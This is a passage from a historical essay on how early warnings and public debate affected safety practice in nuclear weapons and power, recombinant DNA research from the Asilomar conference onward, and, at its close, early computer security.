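Szilard's aims changed before the war ended. The University of Chicago laboratory where he worked solved its main problems early, which gave people there time to think about what would follow. According to CERN Courier, Szilard, James Franck and others tried to tell policymakers that the ideas behind the bomb could not stay secret and that many nations could build one if they had the material. They wanted international control. Bush told President Truman much the same in September 1945, and warned that a secret race "can lead to a very unhappy world".

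After Hiroshima the scientists could speak openly, and they organised. The Federation of Atomic Scientists lobbied Congress for civilian rather than military control of atomic energy. It had some early success with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC).

The scientists who campaigned for international control failed to prevent the arms race. Wellerstein says that even military men commonly supported international control at first, and that people abandoned the idea only when relations with the Soviet Union worsened. The FBI and the House Un-American Activities Committee then pursued the scientists' federation, leaking information selectively and accusing several members of communist sympathies. The members' lawyers often could not see the evidence because officials said it was secret. *Scientists, Politics, and the Bomb*, in Air & Space Forces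 Magazine, lists the AEC's decision to revoke the security clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the bomb, among the events that further divided scientists.

The scientists knew the technology better than anyone, and they had correctly and publicly predicted the arms race. But their remedy required agreement between two governments that mistrusted each other, which public discussion among American physicists could not bring about. In *How Scientists and Engineers Can Help Shape Technologies*, Glaser (2025) told a meeting of physicists that the number of nuclear weapons in the world is rising for the first time since the Cold War.

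### Expert review of the first reactors

In 1954 Congress opened nuclear energy to private companies and gave the Atomic Energy Commission three jobs: building weapons, promoting commercial reactors and protecting the public from the reactors' hazards. In *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (2010), J. Samuel Walker and Thomas Wellock, historians employed by the agency's successor, judge that one body could not do all three well. They describe a staff that took safety seriously but felt more urgency about getting reactors built. One commissioner worried in 1955 that "unnecessary regulation" would destroy the industry before it got started.

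Discussion of accidents began before any commercial plant was running. A General Electric manager told Congress in 1954 that accidents were possible however careful the industry was. The AEC's own staff and a panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reviewed each reactor proposal.

In January 1956 a group of utilities applied to build a fast breeder reactor, which makes more fuel than it uses, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's safety panel reported privately that too little was known to be sure that the reactor could run there without danger to the public. The AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, then let slip to Congress that he had already agreed to attend the ground-breaking. A fellow commissioner, Thomas Murray, revealed the panel's doubts, but the AEC refused to give the report to the governor of Michigan. It granted the permit by three votes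 to one, adding the word "conditional". Harold Vance, who voted for it, admitted that the AEC would not ordinarily issue a permit before it was satisfied about safety, but said that waiting might delay "a very important program".

Congress responded in 1957 by making the expert panel a statutory body and requiring it to publish its reports on reactor applications. It also required a public hearing on each application. Walker and Wellock say that the AEC opposed these changes but accepted them because the same law, the Price-Anderson Act, provided government coverage for reactor damage, which the AEC wanted. Private insurers would cover only $60 million of damage per reactor, and the act provided up to $500 million more from the government.

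The quarrel over the breeder therefore led to written safety rules without an accident, 22 years before Three Mile Island. The insurance was less helpful because it moved part of any loss from the companies to taxpayers, which put the companies in the position of the developer in the invented example. Industry leaders had said they would not go on without it.

Radiation limits have a different history. Doctors and scientists set the first American limit for workers in 1934, before nuclear power existed but after X-rays and radium had already injured many people. Experts later tightened it several times, and by 1948 they had halved the original figure.

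### The disputes of the 1960s and 1970s

Fallout from weapons tests made radiation front-page news in the 1950s. Expert bodies lowered their recommended exposure limits, and the AEC adopted them. People who had worried about fallout then began to worry about reactors. In 1963 and 1964, protests helped to stop proposed plants in the middle of New York City and at Bodega Bay, California, close to the San Andreas fault.

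Utilities then rushed to buy reactors, ordering four in 1965 and 31 in 1967. Many were rated at 800 to 1,100 megawatts, when operating experience was limited to plants of about 200 megawatts. Between 1965 and 1970 the AEC's regulatory staff grew by about 50%, while its licensing and inspection work grew by about 600%. Collingridge would have expected control to become harder under these conditions.

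The expert panel warned of a new danger in 1966. If a large reactor lost its cooling water, the fuel might melt through the containment building, the heavy shell meant to keep radioactive material in. A task force agreed in 1967 that this could happen if the emergency cooling system failed. Preventing such an accident now depended on that system, which engineers had hardly tested, but the AEC moved money from these safety tests to breeder reactors.

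In small experiments in 1970 and 1971, researchers heated a model core nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor, let its cooling water escape through a break and then injected emergency water. About 90% of the emergency water ran out through the break without reaching the core. The result was alarming but far from conclusive, because the model differed from a real reactor in many ways. The AEC tried to keep it from the public, and even from the congressional committee that oversaw the agency, while it wrote interim rules. Walker and Wellock attribute this secrecy to the agency's fear that a public debate would slow the building of reactors.

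The news came out anyway. The Union of Concerned Scientists, founded in 1969, called the interim rules "operationally vague and meaningless", and scientists in the AEC's own laboratories shared some of these doubts. Public hearings began in 1972 and took up 135 days. They produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript, a few small but important changes to the rules, and headlines that damaged the AEC's credibility. Here the prospect of public alarm had made the agency more secretive, which is one way early warnings can backfire.

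Protest changed companies' behaviour more clearly when it cost them money. Reactors warmed the rivers and lakes that supplied their cooling water, and utilities at first refused to pay for cooling towers. Walker and Wellock report that the utilities changed their minds once lawsuits, delays and damage to their reputation cost more than the towers. By 1971 most new plants on inland waters included cooling systems.

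Critics complained that the Atomic Energy Commission could not both promote and police the nuclear industry. Congress divided the commission in 1974 and gave regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It did so partly because of this criticism and partly because President Nixon wanted an agency that would license plants faster during the energy crisis.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape from the reactor. The instruments did not make this clear, and more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes. The emergency cooling started as designed, but the operators misunderstood what was happening and cut it to a trickle. About half the core melted. The containment building held, and very little radioactive material escaped.

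After the accident at Three Mile Island, President Carter appointed a commission of twelve, chaired by John Kemeny, a mathematician and president of Dartmouth College. Its report, *The Need for Change* (1979), called for changes in organisation, procedures and practices, and "above all" in attitudes. The members thought that years without injury to the public had turned a belief that plants were safe enough into a conviction. They also found that regulators and companies had come to equate compliance with the rules with safety. They wrote that only an "absorbing concern with safety" would bring safety about.

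The way earlier discussion framed risk had contributed to the problem. Engineers had asked what the worst equipment failure would be and decided it was a break in a huge pipe. Only automatic equipment can respond quickly enough to such a break, so they studied equipment. Small leaks develop slowly, and their outcome depends on what operators do. The President's Commission found that people had paid much less attention to small leaks, although they were likely to be far more common.

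Training followed the same priorities. In an account printed in MIT Technology Review, Kemeny described asking a man about his training programme for operators. The man said engineers had once given many of the lectures, but nobody could understand them, so his first rule was to ban engineers from the training.

Thirteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied the reactor system, wrote about a similar incident at another plant. Operators there had wrongly turned off the emergency cooling, and he warned that next time the result could be very serious. He urged the company to send out clear instructions, but nobody sent any before the accident. The commission called this a lack of "closure", meaning that people raised and studied safety questions but did not settle them or tell those who needed to know.

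The commission acknowledged that its judgement of the whole industry was partly an extrapolation, because it had examined one accident and some of the organisations behind it.

### INPO and peer pressure

The President's Commission recommended that the industry "set and police its own standards of excellence" and suggested that the new Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) might do it. Industry leaders had formed INPO less than six months after the accident.

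*Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)* (Wallace, 2011) describes how INPO sent teams, including staff from other companies, to inspect each plant. It reported its findings confidentially to the company's senior management. If a company did not improve, INPO went to its board, and the pressure could lead to a change of leadership or the closure of a plant. All the chief executives attended an annual conference, so the head of a poorly performing company had to face the people whose businesses it was endangering. A plant's rating also affected the price and extent of its insurance.

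The political scientist Joseph Rees's 1994 book about INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*, takes its title from the belief that a serious accident at any plant would hurt every company in the industry. This belief gave competent operators a reason, which firms in most industries lack, to interfere with incompetent ones.

Even so, some members challenged INPO during its first five years. According to Wallace, senior executives reviewed it and gave it more authority. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also endorsed some of INPO's programmes, so the industry's self-governance had some regulatory backing.

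Wallace compares typical American plants in the 1980s with those of 2011:

| Measure | 1980s | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity factor (output as a share of the maximum possible) | 63% | 91% |
| Automatic emergency shutdowns per plant per year | 7 | 0 |
| Radiation exposure | Within legal limits | One sixth of the 1980s level |

These figures come from the industry. Wallace is a former vice chairman of Constellation Energy, a utility that owned reactors, and he was arguing that self-regulation works. His figures start in the 1980s, when INPO already existed, so they cannot show what plants were like before it. Capacity factor measures output, which companies have a commercial reason to raise. Still, shutdowns and radiation exposure are more closely related to safety, and the changes are large. INPO's inspection reports would be a better test, but they are confidential.

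### Chernobyl and the phrase "safety culture"

On 26 April 1986 operators at the Chernobyl plant in the Soviet Union turned off safety systems for a test and lost control of the reactor. It exploded, and since it had no containment building, radioactive material spread across much of Europe. Walker and Wellock report that iodine-131 from Chernobyl reached three times the level around Three Mile Island that was measured after the accident there.

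The IAEA's advisory group introduced the phrase "safety culture" in its 1986 review of the Chernobyl accident, but both the idea and the practice were older. The Kemeny Commission had already described an attitude that puts safety ahead of compliance, and INPO had been inspecting American plants for years.

The term "safety culture" may have helped the lesson of Chernobyl spread. Supporters of nuclear power in the United States correctly replied that their reactors had a different design and had containment buildings, so American companies had little to learn from an account that blamed only the Soviet reactor. A warning about how organisations treat safety applied to them too, and it could later apply to industries without reactors. Researchers have since used surveys to study whether plants with a stronger safety culture also perform better.

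### Accidents, money or protest

The timing of the reforms supports the view that accidents drove them. INPO and many new federal requirements for training, control rooms and inspection followed Three Mile Island within a few years. Walker's history, *Three Mile Island*, calls the accident the most important event in fifty years of American nuclear regulation. The ignored memorandum also supports this view, because it described the fault before the accident and changed nothing. But the accident's direct cost, which the Kemeny Commission put at $1 billion to $2 billion, seems to have influenced the industry more than the slight harm to health did.

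Shared financial exposure is a plausible explanation for the creation of INPO after Three Mile Island. Wallace says that companies cancelled 100 new plants after the accident, though some might have done so anyway, since Walker and Wellock date the last orders for new reactors to 1978. A larger difficulty is that supporters of nuclear power had understood in the 1950s that one accident could destroy the industry or set it back for years, yet they did not create anything like INPO. Knowing that they depended on one another was not enough, but after Three Mile Island they had also seen how much an accident could cost them.

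Earlier protest and expert argument probably reduced the damage when an accident came. Walker and Wellock credit the policy of building several independent layers of protection with preventing a large release of radioactive material at Three Mile Island. Engineers had developed that policy over two decades, under questioning from the expert panel and later from outside critics. Chernobyl had no containment building, and the consequences of its accident were far worse. The United States and the Soviet Union differed in too many other ways for a clean comparison, but the contrast suggests that early discussion helped. Protest had also helped to produce an independent regulator, which could impose new rules at once.

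Protest is harder to connect with better daily operation. The disputes were about sites, cooling systems, the heating of rivers and permitted releases, and rarely about how a shift crew should read its instruments. They may even have harmed daily operation somewhat, if the growing body of rules encouraged companies to confuse compliance with safety.

The most likely explanation is that early public discussion led to much of the safety equipment and the creation of a regulator, the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island made companies attend to their operators, and the companies' shared exposure to the consequences of another accident kept them under pressure after the initial alarm faded. Nobody can say how much each factor contributed, because there are no figures on daily practice before 1979 and no similar industry that avoided an accident to compare it with.

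### Why talk about the bomb did not help power plants

By the time of the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, Americans had been discussing nuclear danger for more than thirty years. Most of that discussion was about the danger from governments, and the proposed remedies were international control, treaties and secrecy. Shift supervisors at power plants could learn nothing from it about equipment failures such as the stuck valve in that accident.

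The early public discussion also reached the wrong people. Scientists addressed presidents, Congress and the public, but utility executives decided how to train operators. Those executives brought their habits from coal, including the practice of building ever larger plants by scaling up smaller designs. Congress also followed fossil-fuel practice in 1954, when it set the length of a reactor licence at 40 years because utilities paid off fossil-fuel plants over that period. Organisational imprinting would predict this, since the companies adopted the customs of their own industry rather than the physicists' worries.

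Fear of the bomb even made some officials less patient about reactor safety. In 1953 President Eisenhower described the horror of nuclear war to the United Nations and said the same force could greatly benefit mankind. Walker and Wellock say that as weapons grew more terrible, officials became more eager to demonstrate the peaceful uses of atomic energy, which added to the urgency at the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC).

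Some of the debate about nuclear weapons carried over to nuclear power because fallout and reactors shared a hazard, low-level radiation. The argument over that hazard led to stricter radiation limits at power plants and to the first organised opposition to building them.

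## Case history: genetic engineering

The biologists who worried about recombinant DNA in the early 1970s mostly warned one another, whereas the atomic scientists had addressed governments. The biologists also had to change their own habits.

### A telephone call in 1971

Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford was preparing to join DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, to bacterial DNA and put the hybrid into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. His graduate student Janet Mertz described the plan at a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. One of her instructors, the microbiologist Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg on 28 June 1971 to object. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) reports that Pollack later called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition". Berg was indignant, but he consulted other scientists and by the autumn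 had postponed the step that worried them. He also asked Pollack to help organise a conference on the hazards of tumour viruses.

Pollack's concerns were based partly on real accidents. In the early 1960s researchers had found SV40 in some batches of polio vaccine, which manufacturers grew in monkey kidney cells, and several million people had received contaminated doses. Laboratory infections had also killed scientists. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, had laboratories on its campus dedicated to the memory of researchers who had caught fatal diseases through their work. Recombinant DNA had harmed nobody, but the people discussing it knew of accidents with the materials used to make it.

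Microbiologists had learned from those accidents to be careful, but most of the biochemists and geneticists crowding into the field had not had that training. They handled viruses on open benches and sucked up cultures by mouth through glass tubes plugged with cotton. A profession can therefore lose the safety habits it learned from accidents when newcomers arrive from other fields.

Some scientists were already trying to set rules privately. In August 1971 James Watson, co-discoverer of DNA's structure and new head of Cold Spring Harbor, confronted Andrew Lewis, a young NIH virologist, for not sharing samples of unusual hybrid viruses. Watson listed ways he could force Lewis to hand them over. Lewis answered that he wanted recipients to acknowledge the possible hazards and take precautions. He supplied the samples a month later but kept pressing his superiors to require a written undertaking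 from recipients of such viruses, and the NIH eventually introduced one.

Berg's conference on tumour viruses met in January 1973 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. About 100 scientists attended and found no evidence that any of the viruses had caused cancer in people, including those who had received the contaminated vaccine. Lewis came away less worried about laboratory viruses. Some participants complained that colleagues were spreading fear unnecessarily, and others worried that safer facilities would use up research money.

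### Two letters and a moratorium

In June 1973 the biochemist Herbert Boyer told the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, a small annual meeting, about a simple way to join DNA from different organisms. "Now we can combine any DNA," someone called out. Two younger researchers asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, to schedule a discussion of the hazards. On the last morning the remaining scientists discussed them for about half an hour and voted to send the American academies a letter, which Singer and Söll then wrote. In *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace 2015), Singer recalls that the vote to write was overwhelming but the majority for publishing the letter was smaller.

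The National Academy of Sciences asked Berg to form a committee, which met for a day in April 1974. Berg remembered one member, Norton Zinder, saying that if they had any guts they would tell people not to do these experiments. Berg was concerned too. He recalled in Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) that scientists kept telephoning him to ask for materials, and that when he asked about the risks of what they planned, they had not thought about them.

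In July 1974 eleven scientists, including Berg, Baltimore, Watson, Boyer and Boyer's collaborator Stanley Cohen, published a letter in the leading journals. They urged everyone in the field to join them in putting off two kinds of experiment until someone had assessed the hazards. One kind might give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other used DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses. They also asked the NIH to set up an advisory committee and proposed an international meeting early in 1975.

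Grace found that everybody observed the moratorium, even though many scientists disagreed with it and no law or funder enforced it. Her evidence is largely participants' recollections, and nobody inspected laboratories. Still, a breach would probably have become known, since scientists would have had to publish a forbidden experiment to get any credit for it.

*Doomsday*, a Time magazine report from the period, compared the appeal to the physicists' attempt in 1939 to keep fission research secret, which largely collapsed when one laboratory in Paris refused to join. The physicists had wanted colleagues to withhold results for as long as the danger lasted. Berg's group asked for much less, only that colleagues postpone a few experiments until a meeting months away. Grace reports that the committee kept its list short partly so that others would accept it.

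Scientists reacted to the letter in very different ways. Roy Curtiss, a bacterial geneticist in Alabama, sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum promising to stop the work and arguing for tighter restrictions. Ephraim Anderson, a British expert on intestinal infections, wrote that he wished the American statement "had been presented less pompously".

### Asilomar, February 1975

About 140 scientists, 16 journalists and a few lawyers came to the second Asilomar conference. Berg chose the scientists himself, and the journalists agreed to publish nothing until the meeting ended. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened it by ruling out discussion of human genetic engineering and the use of the technique in weapons. He also told the scientists that if they could not agree, there was nobody else to turn to.

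Three expert panels had drafted proposals, one of which recommended classifying experiments in detail by risk. Anderson asked that panel's members to raise their hands if they had handled organisms that could cause epidemics, and they admitted they had too little experience of this. Watson called for an end to the moratorium he had helped to start, and Singer immediately asked him what had changed in six months. The British biologist Sydney Brenner asked whether anyone believed the work could be done "with absolutely no hazard". On the panel for animal viruses, Lewis disagreed with colleagues who thought existing precautions were nearly sufficient, and he wrote his own minority report. A day later the panel moved towards his position in a new report, with the agreement of all eight signatories.

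On the third evening several lawyers spoke. Roger Dworkin, a law professor, explained how courts might hold scientists liable for an accident and suggested that the US secretary of labor might end up deciding the rules. Berg recalled that the lawyers "put the fear of God into the audience". In terms of the invented example of the developer who bears a fifth of the loss, the lawyers were telling the scientists that their share might be much larger than they had assumed. By Thursday morning the scientists were more willing to accept restrictions, although they understood the hazard no better than they had on Wednesday afternoon.

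The organisers wrote a statement overnight. They had decided not to hold a vote because they expected to lose, but Brenner asked the meeting to vote on whether work should resume with appropriate safeguards, and almost everyone agreed. After a morning of argument over details, Berg asked for a show of hands on the whole statement.

Accounts of that vote differ. Grace names three opponents: Watson, Cohen and the Nobel laureate Joshua Lederberg. This matches Cohen's memory of seeing only two other hands raised with his. Fredrickson cites an observer who counted "somewhere about four hands", and adds that Waclaw Szybalski and Philippe Kourilsky both said they had voted against it too. Kourilsky remembered four or five hands, which would fit a total of five opponents, so Cohen probably did not see them all.

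The small number may also understate the opposition. Cohen objected that he could not vote for a text whose final wording he had not seen, and the organisers edited it afterwards, which annoyed some participants. Cohen later said that people who disagreed had been afraid to say so, and Boyer called the conference a nightmare.

### Containment in plain words

The published statement, *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), described two kinds of precaution and rested on the principle that their strength should match the estimated risk.

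*Physical containment* means keeping organisms inside the laboratory with equipment, building design and careful habits. *Biological containment* means working with organisms too weak to survive outside it. Brenner argued for biological containment at the conference, and some of the scientists worked late into the night designing a safer organism. The two methods support each other, because a researcher's mistake is less serious if the bacteria involved are weakened.

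| Level of risk | Main precautions |
|---|---|
| Minimal | Laboratory coats; no eating, drinking or smoking; prompt disinfection of spills |
| Low | Also no sucking up liquids by mouth, restricted access, and enclosed cabinets for work that produces spray |
| Moderate | Also gloves, air pressure that draws air inwards, and only weakened organisms |
| High | Also air locks, showers and changes of clothing, and treatment of exhaust air and waste |

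The organisers also listed a few experiments that nobody should attempt with the equipment then available. They admitted that their risk estimates were intuitive, and recommended starting with strict standards and changing them as knowledge improved. This approach fits David Collingridge's argument for keeping decisions about technology easy to correct, since relaxing a laboratory safety rule is much easier than redesigning an industry.

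The NIH's new advisory committee adopted the statement as interim rules the day after the conference ended, and the NIH issued full guidelines in June 1976. Researchers had to follow the guidelines to receive NIH money, and since the NIH paid for most of this research in the United States, few academic biologists could ignore them. Private companies legally could, because the guidelines were not laws.

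### Public reaction and relaxation

The scientists expected the conference to reassure people, but the newspapers, which had paid little attention until then, printed what Time called "exaggerated doomsday prophecies". When Harvard wanted to build a containment laboratory in 1976, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked whether the university's scientists might create a monster. After a hearing that lasted until one in the morning, the city council ordered a three-month halt and appointed a board of residents, including a nun, an engineer and a community activist.

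The members of this board visited laboratories and listened to more than 100 hours of testimony. They then recommended rules that largely followed the NIH's, and Cambridge became the first American city to legislate on recombinant DNA. Given enough time, people with no stake in the research came to much the same conclusion as the scientists. This weakens the argument that scientists had to decide alone because the public would have stopped the work.

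By 1978 members of Congress had introduced 16 bills to regulate recombinant DNA research. One would have punished violations with fines of up to $50,000 and imprisonment, and another would have created a national commission with a majority of non-scientists. Scientists lobbied against the bills, and none became law. Berg drafted a letter in 1978 pointing out that researchers had published more than 250 studies with no sign of harm. The NIH relaxed its rules at the end of that year and again in 1980, when it moved nearly all experiments to the lowest containment level. *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995) reports that by 1995 most such experiments were unregulated and good high schools taught them.

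### Grace's assessment

Grace interviewed Berg, Baltimore and the geneticist George Church for her study, and used the historian Sheldon Krimsky's account of the controversy. She judged that the organisers had achieved their immediate aims. The moratorium held, the scientists reached agreement, and researchers followed the resulting rules.

The danger turned out to be almost non-existent, and scientists still disagree about whether the people at Asilomar could have known this. As Grace notes, they may have been right to prepare for the danger even if they thought it unlikely. However, their precautions were never tested, which makes them hard to judge.

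Grace asked how much the precautions would have helped if the fears had been justified. Suppose an organism escapes about once a month, and careful procedures halve the chance. If the organism causes stomach aches, the procedures would halve the number of cases. If a single escape could destroy civilisation, they would delay the disaster by about a month. The bacteria weakened as a precaution also proved hardier than their designers had believed. Grace thought the precautions would have helped somewhat if the organisms had been dangerous, but could not say whether they would have helped enough.

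She found a clearer benefit in ordinary laboratory safety. Berg told her that disease specialists had been appalled to see students pouring gallons of bacterial culture down the drain, and that the guidelines forced people to learn safer methods. Church thought the emphasis on physical containment also helped with natural germs, which were more dangerous than any of the engineered ones. Neither had infection figures from before and after 1975, but both thought the change was real. The change is the best evidence in this case that early discussion improved daily practice, because it reached biochemists who had shown little interest in safety before.

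Companies followed the rules voluntarily. According to Grace, they did so more strictly than most universities because they had more money for safety and strong reasons to avoid trouble. Here too she relied mainly on participants, and Baltimore's statement that everyone in industry obeyed every recommendation was not based on an audit. But his claim is consistent with the rat insulin gene episode, in which university scientists, not a company, admitted breaking the rules.

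The Asilomar organisers dealt with immediate risks. Baltimore told Grace that the participants spent little time on dangers more than about five years away, and Grace found no precaution aimed at risks fifteen or more years away. Nobody seems to have predicted the simple method of joining DNA before it appeared. Singer wrote in 1978 that trying to predict when particular advances would come was "a foolish exercise doomed to failure". Asilomar is therefore weak evidence about warnings that come decades in advance.

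More general discussion beforehand does seem to have helped. In 1970 Singer invited Berg to dinner with Leon Kass, who wrote about the ethics of the new biology, and Kass later sent Berg letters on the subject. Mertz had come to Stanford from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where students and scientists were protesting about military research. Grace thinks this background made people readier to take Pollack's objection seriously. None of it concerned a specific experiment, so it seems to have helped more by getting people used to thinking about the ethics of research than by predicting particular risks.

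### Three ways to remember it

In 2025, the historian Luis Campos helped to organise a conference at Asilomar, fifty years after the February 1975 meeting there. *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* (Cernea Clark, 2025) reports that his opening address described three competing versions of the original meeting. In one, it is a model of responsible self-governance. In another, it needlessly disrupted science and harmed scientists. In the third, a self-serving elite used it to avoid outside control.

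Watson is the best-known advocate of the view that Asilomar did needless harm. He complained that for a couple of years he had thought only about regulations and not about science, and by 1977 he was calling it "hopelessly overblown". Researchers did lose time, and cleaning up after the moratorium became what Distillations calls "a second career" for Berg. But the disruption did not last. By 1980 the NIH was funding more than 1,000 recombinant DNA projects and investors were rushing to buy shares in Genentech, the company Boyer had co-founded. Nobody can show that the delay stopped a particular treatment, although it would be hard to detect that a treatment had arrived two years late.

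There is good evidence that the scientists wanted to avoid outside control. Stevens and Newman (2025), in *Asilomar déjà vu?*, quote Baltimore telling an audience at MIT in 1974 that the coming meeting was a way of "avoiding governmental responses", which he thought would restrict researchers too much. They give no reference for the remark, and both are long-standing critics of the biotechnology industry, so it would be unwise to rely on the quotation alone. But Grace cites a 1976 letter in which Singer wrote, "We are all trying to stop any interest in legislation", because she thought laws would be inflexible. Guidelines are indeed easier to change. Fear of legislation also helped persuade reluctant scientists to accept the precautions, so the motive does not make them worthless.

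The organisers' omissions are harder to defend. They framed the risk as the accidental escape of an organism, made scientists responsible for it and prescribed containment, which left out other hazards. Baltimore and Berg told Grace that the meeting succeeded because it kept to scientific questions. A later organiser agrees, recalling in an article excerpted by the Genetic Literacy Project that participants at a 25th-anniversary gathering thought the original had succeeded only because of its narrow scope.

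Berg said that the participants had left out weapons because they had no control over germ warfare. An international treaty banning biological weapons was about to come into force, and one of the expert panels called for a treaty against military use of the new technique. But Cobb (2025) writes in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* that the Soviet Union had recently started a secret biological weapons programme, and that members of the Soviet delegation at Asilomar were involved in it. Discussing weapons at the conference would probably not have stopped them.

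The discussion also left out commerce, which was a more awkward omission. Stanford and the University of California had secretly applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in 1974, the year both men signed the letter asking other scientists to wait. Berg was horrified when he found out, a few weeks before the conference. Cobb argues that if the application had become public then, the scientists' attempt to regulate themselves would have looked like a way to get rich.

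The third omission was human genetic engineering. Berg and Singer later called it premature to discuss such distant applications, but many people outside the conference were worried about them. A group called Science for the People sent the participants an open letter asking them to continue the moratorium until the public had a say. Jonathan Beckwith, whose team had been the first to isolate a gene, was among those who signed it. The scientists did not formally discuss the letter.

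J. Benjamin Hurlbut, a historian of biology, makes a broader criticism in a 2025 essay excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society. He argues that Asilomar's real legacy is an approach in which scientists govern themselves and expect public trust in return. He writes that this may win acquiescence and protect scientists' independence for a while, but that in the end it has produced "reactive distrust". Berg believed instead that openness had earned scientists a great deal of trust. Neither offered measurements, and the uproar of 1976 and 1977 fits both views, because it began when people read about the meeting and faded when no harm appeared.

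The evidence supports using Asilomar as a model only for managing accident risks in a small field where most researchers depend on one funder and nobody yet has much money at stake.

### Later tests

If Asilomar had created a lasting safety culture, biologists should have shown it when new hazards appeared. They have done so unevenly.

In September 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, aged 18, died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. The NIH committee that grew out of Asilomar was by then spending much of its time on gene therapy, which puts new genes into patients. Investigators found that the university's researchers had not properly reported earlier side effects. The NIH then asked other teams using the same kind of virus to check their records. Those teams had seen 691 serious adverse events and promptly reported only 39, although the NIH guidelines required prompt reporting.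 Compliance with the rule had become much worse in a field where many researchers now had ties to companies. Reporting harm to patients is a different task from containing bacteria, so the Gelsinger case does not show that the older laboratory habits had disappeared.

In 2011 two laboratories disclosed that they had altered bird flu so that it could spread between mammals. In January 2012 flu researchers agreed to a voluntary pause and, like Berg's colleagues, kept to it for about a year, but this time the pause came after the experiments. The US government suspended funding for some work of this type from 2014 to 2017. In 2014, staff at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention also mishandled live anthrax and a dangerous strain of flu. In *Self-Regulation of Science*, Baskin, Gatter and colleagues (2016) acknowledge that such episodes seem to answer the question of whether scientists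 can regulate themselves with "a resounding 'no'", but they conclude from the history of the first NIH guidelines that self-regulation is feasible.

The human applications excluded in 1975 came up for discussion again forty years later, when scientists learned to edit genes cheaply and precisely. Baltimore chaired the committee that organised an international summit on human gene editing in Washington in December 2015. The organisers declared that it would be irresponsible to edit embryos for pregnancy until the safety questions were settled and there was broad agreement in society. Three years later the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos. Scientists condemned him almost unanimously, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

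The norm survived He Jiankui's breach but had failed to prevent it, and the informal checks failed too. He Jiankui had told several American scientists about his plans, and some advised him against them, but none made the plans public. In 1971 a single call had made Berg reconsider. Berg and the caller belonged to the same small community, and Berg cared what its members thought. He Jiankui worked in a different country, under different funders, and seems to have expected praise. Baltimore called the affair a failure of self-regulation by the scientific community. *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment*, a page by an organiser at the 2025 conference, adds that the Asilomar approach equated containment with safety, which is little help with organisms that people intend to release.

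Companies that make DNA to order have a better record. In 2009 several of the largest formed a consortium and agreed to screen orders and customers, to make it harder to buy the genes of a dangerous pathogen. The US government issued voluntary guidance the following year. These companies acted before any known attack with synthetic DNA, as Asilomar's participants had acted before any accident. However, firms outside the consortium did not have to screen, and firms that screened bore a cost their rivals avoided. In 2024 the White House, like the NIH before it, attached a condition to federal funding, telling funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace that policy.

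### Mirror-image bacteria

The molecules of life have a handedness, like gloves, and all known organisms use the same versions. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating bacteria built from the mirror-image versions, because the immune defences of people, animals and plants might not recognise the bacteria. Nobody can make such bacteria yet, and the scientists estimated that it would take at least ten years. They recommended that nobody try, and that funders refuse to pay for the work, unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe. One of them, the biologist Kate Adamala, had been working towards a mirror-image cell and abandoned the project.

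This warning came before any company had a product to protect and much earlier than Pollack's, which concerned an experiment already in preparation. Cobb thinks one lesson of the intervening decades is that people should debate whether to develop a technology before it is commercialised.

The 2025 conference at Asilomar included mirror life in one of its five themes. The roughly 300 participants produced 27 public statements, each with about 30 or more supporters, and some argued that the creation of mirror life was not inevitable. Stevens and Newman had complained beforehand that the organisers seemed more interested in how the research might proceed than in whether to stop it. They had also asked why a technology nobody could yet build was getting more attention than experiments on existing germs. Participants again did not debate human genetic engineering, and they said little about research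 that makes viruses more dangerous, although that research was on the programme.

Scientists met again to discuss mirror life in Paris and Manchester later in 2025, and argued about which earlier steps in the research to restrict. Most of them would give up nothing by agreeing not to make the final organism, but limits on the earlier steps would affect current laboratory work, some of it aimed at longer-lasting medicines. In January 2026 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine founded by veterans of the Manhattan Project, complained that the international community still had no plan for dealing with the risk.

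## Case history: internet and software security

The danger that worried the scientists at Asilomar turned out to be tiny, but early warnings about computer security came true. From 1967 onwards, computer scientists told one another and the American government that people would break into shared computers. A few years later, engineers designed the internet with almost no protection against break-ins, and companies have been adding it ever since.

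### Four early warnings

In the early 1960s most computers ran one batch of jobs at a time in a locked room, so guarding the room was enough to guard the data. Then designers began to build machines that many people could use at once from distant terminals. Willis Ware was an engineer at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the military. In *Security and Privacy in Computer Systems* (1967), he told a conference of computer professionals in Atlantic City that with these machines an eavesdropper could tap the lines, an operator could load a doctored copy of the controlling program, and a clever user could alter the software without anybody noticing.

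Ware pointed out that the armed forces had clearances, rules and punishments, but that a network shared by many companies might have no common authority and perhaps no code of ethics. He expected the owners of private data to pay only for protection against threats they could see, and this protection would be much simpler than the worst attacks called for.

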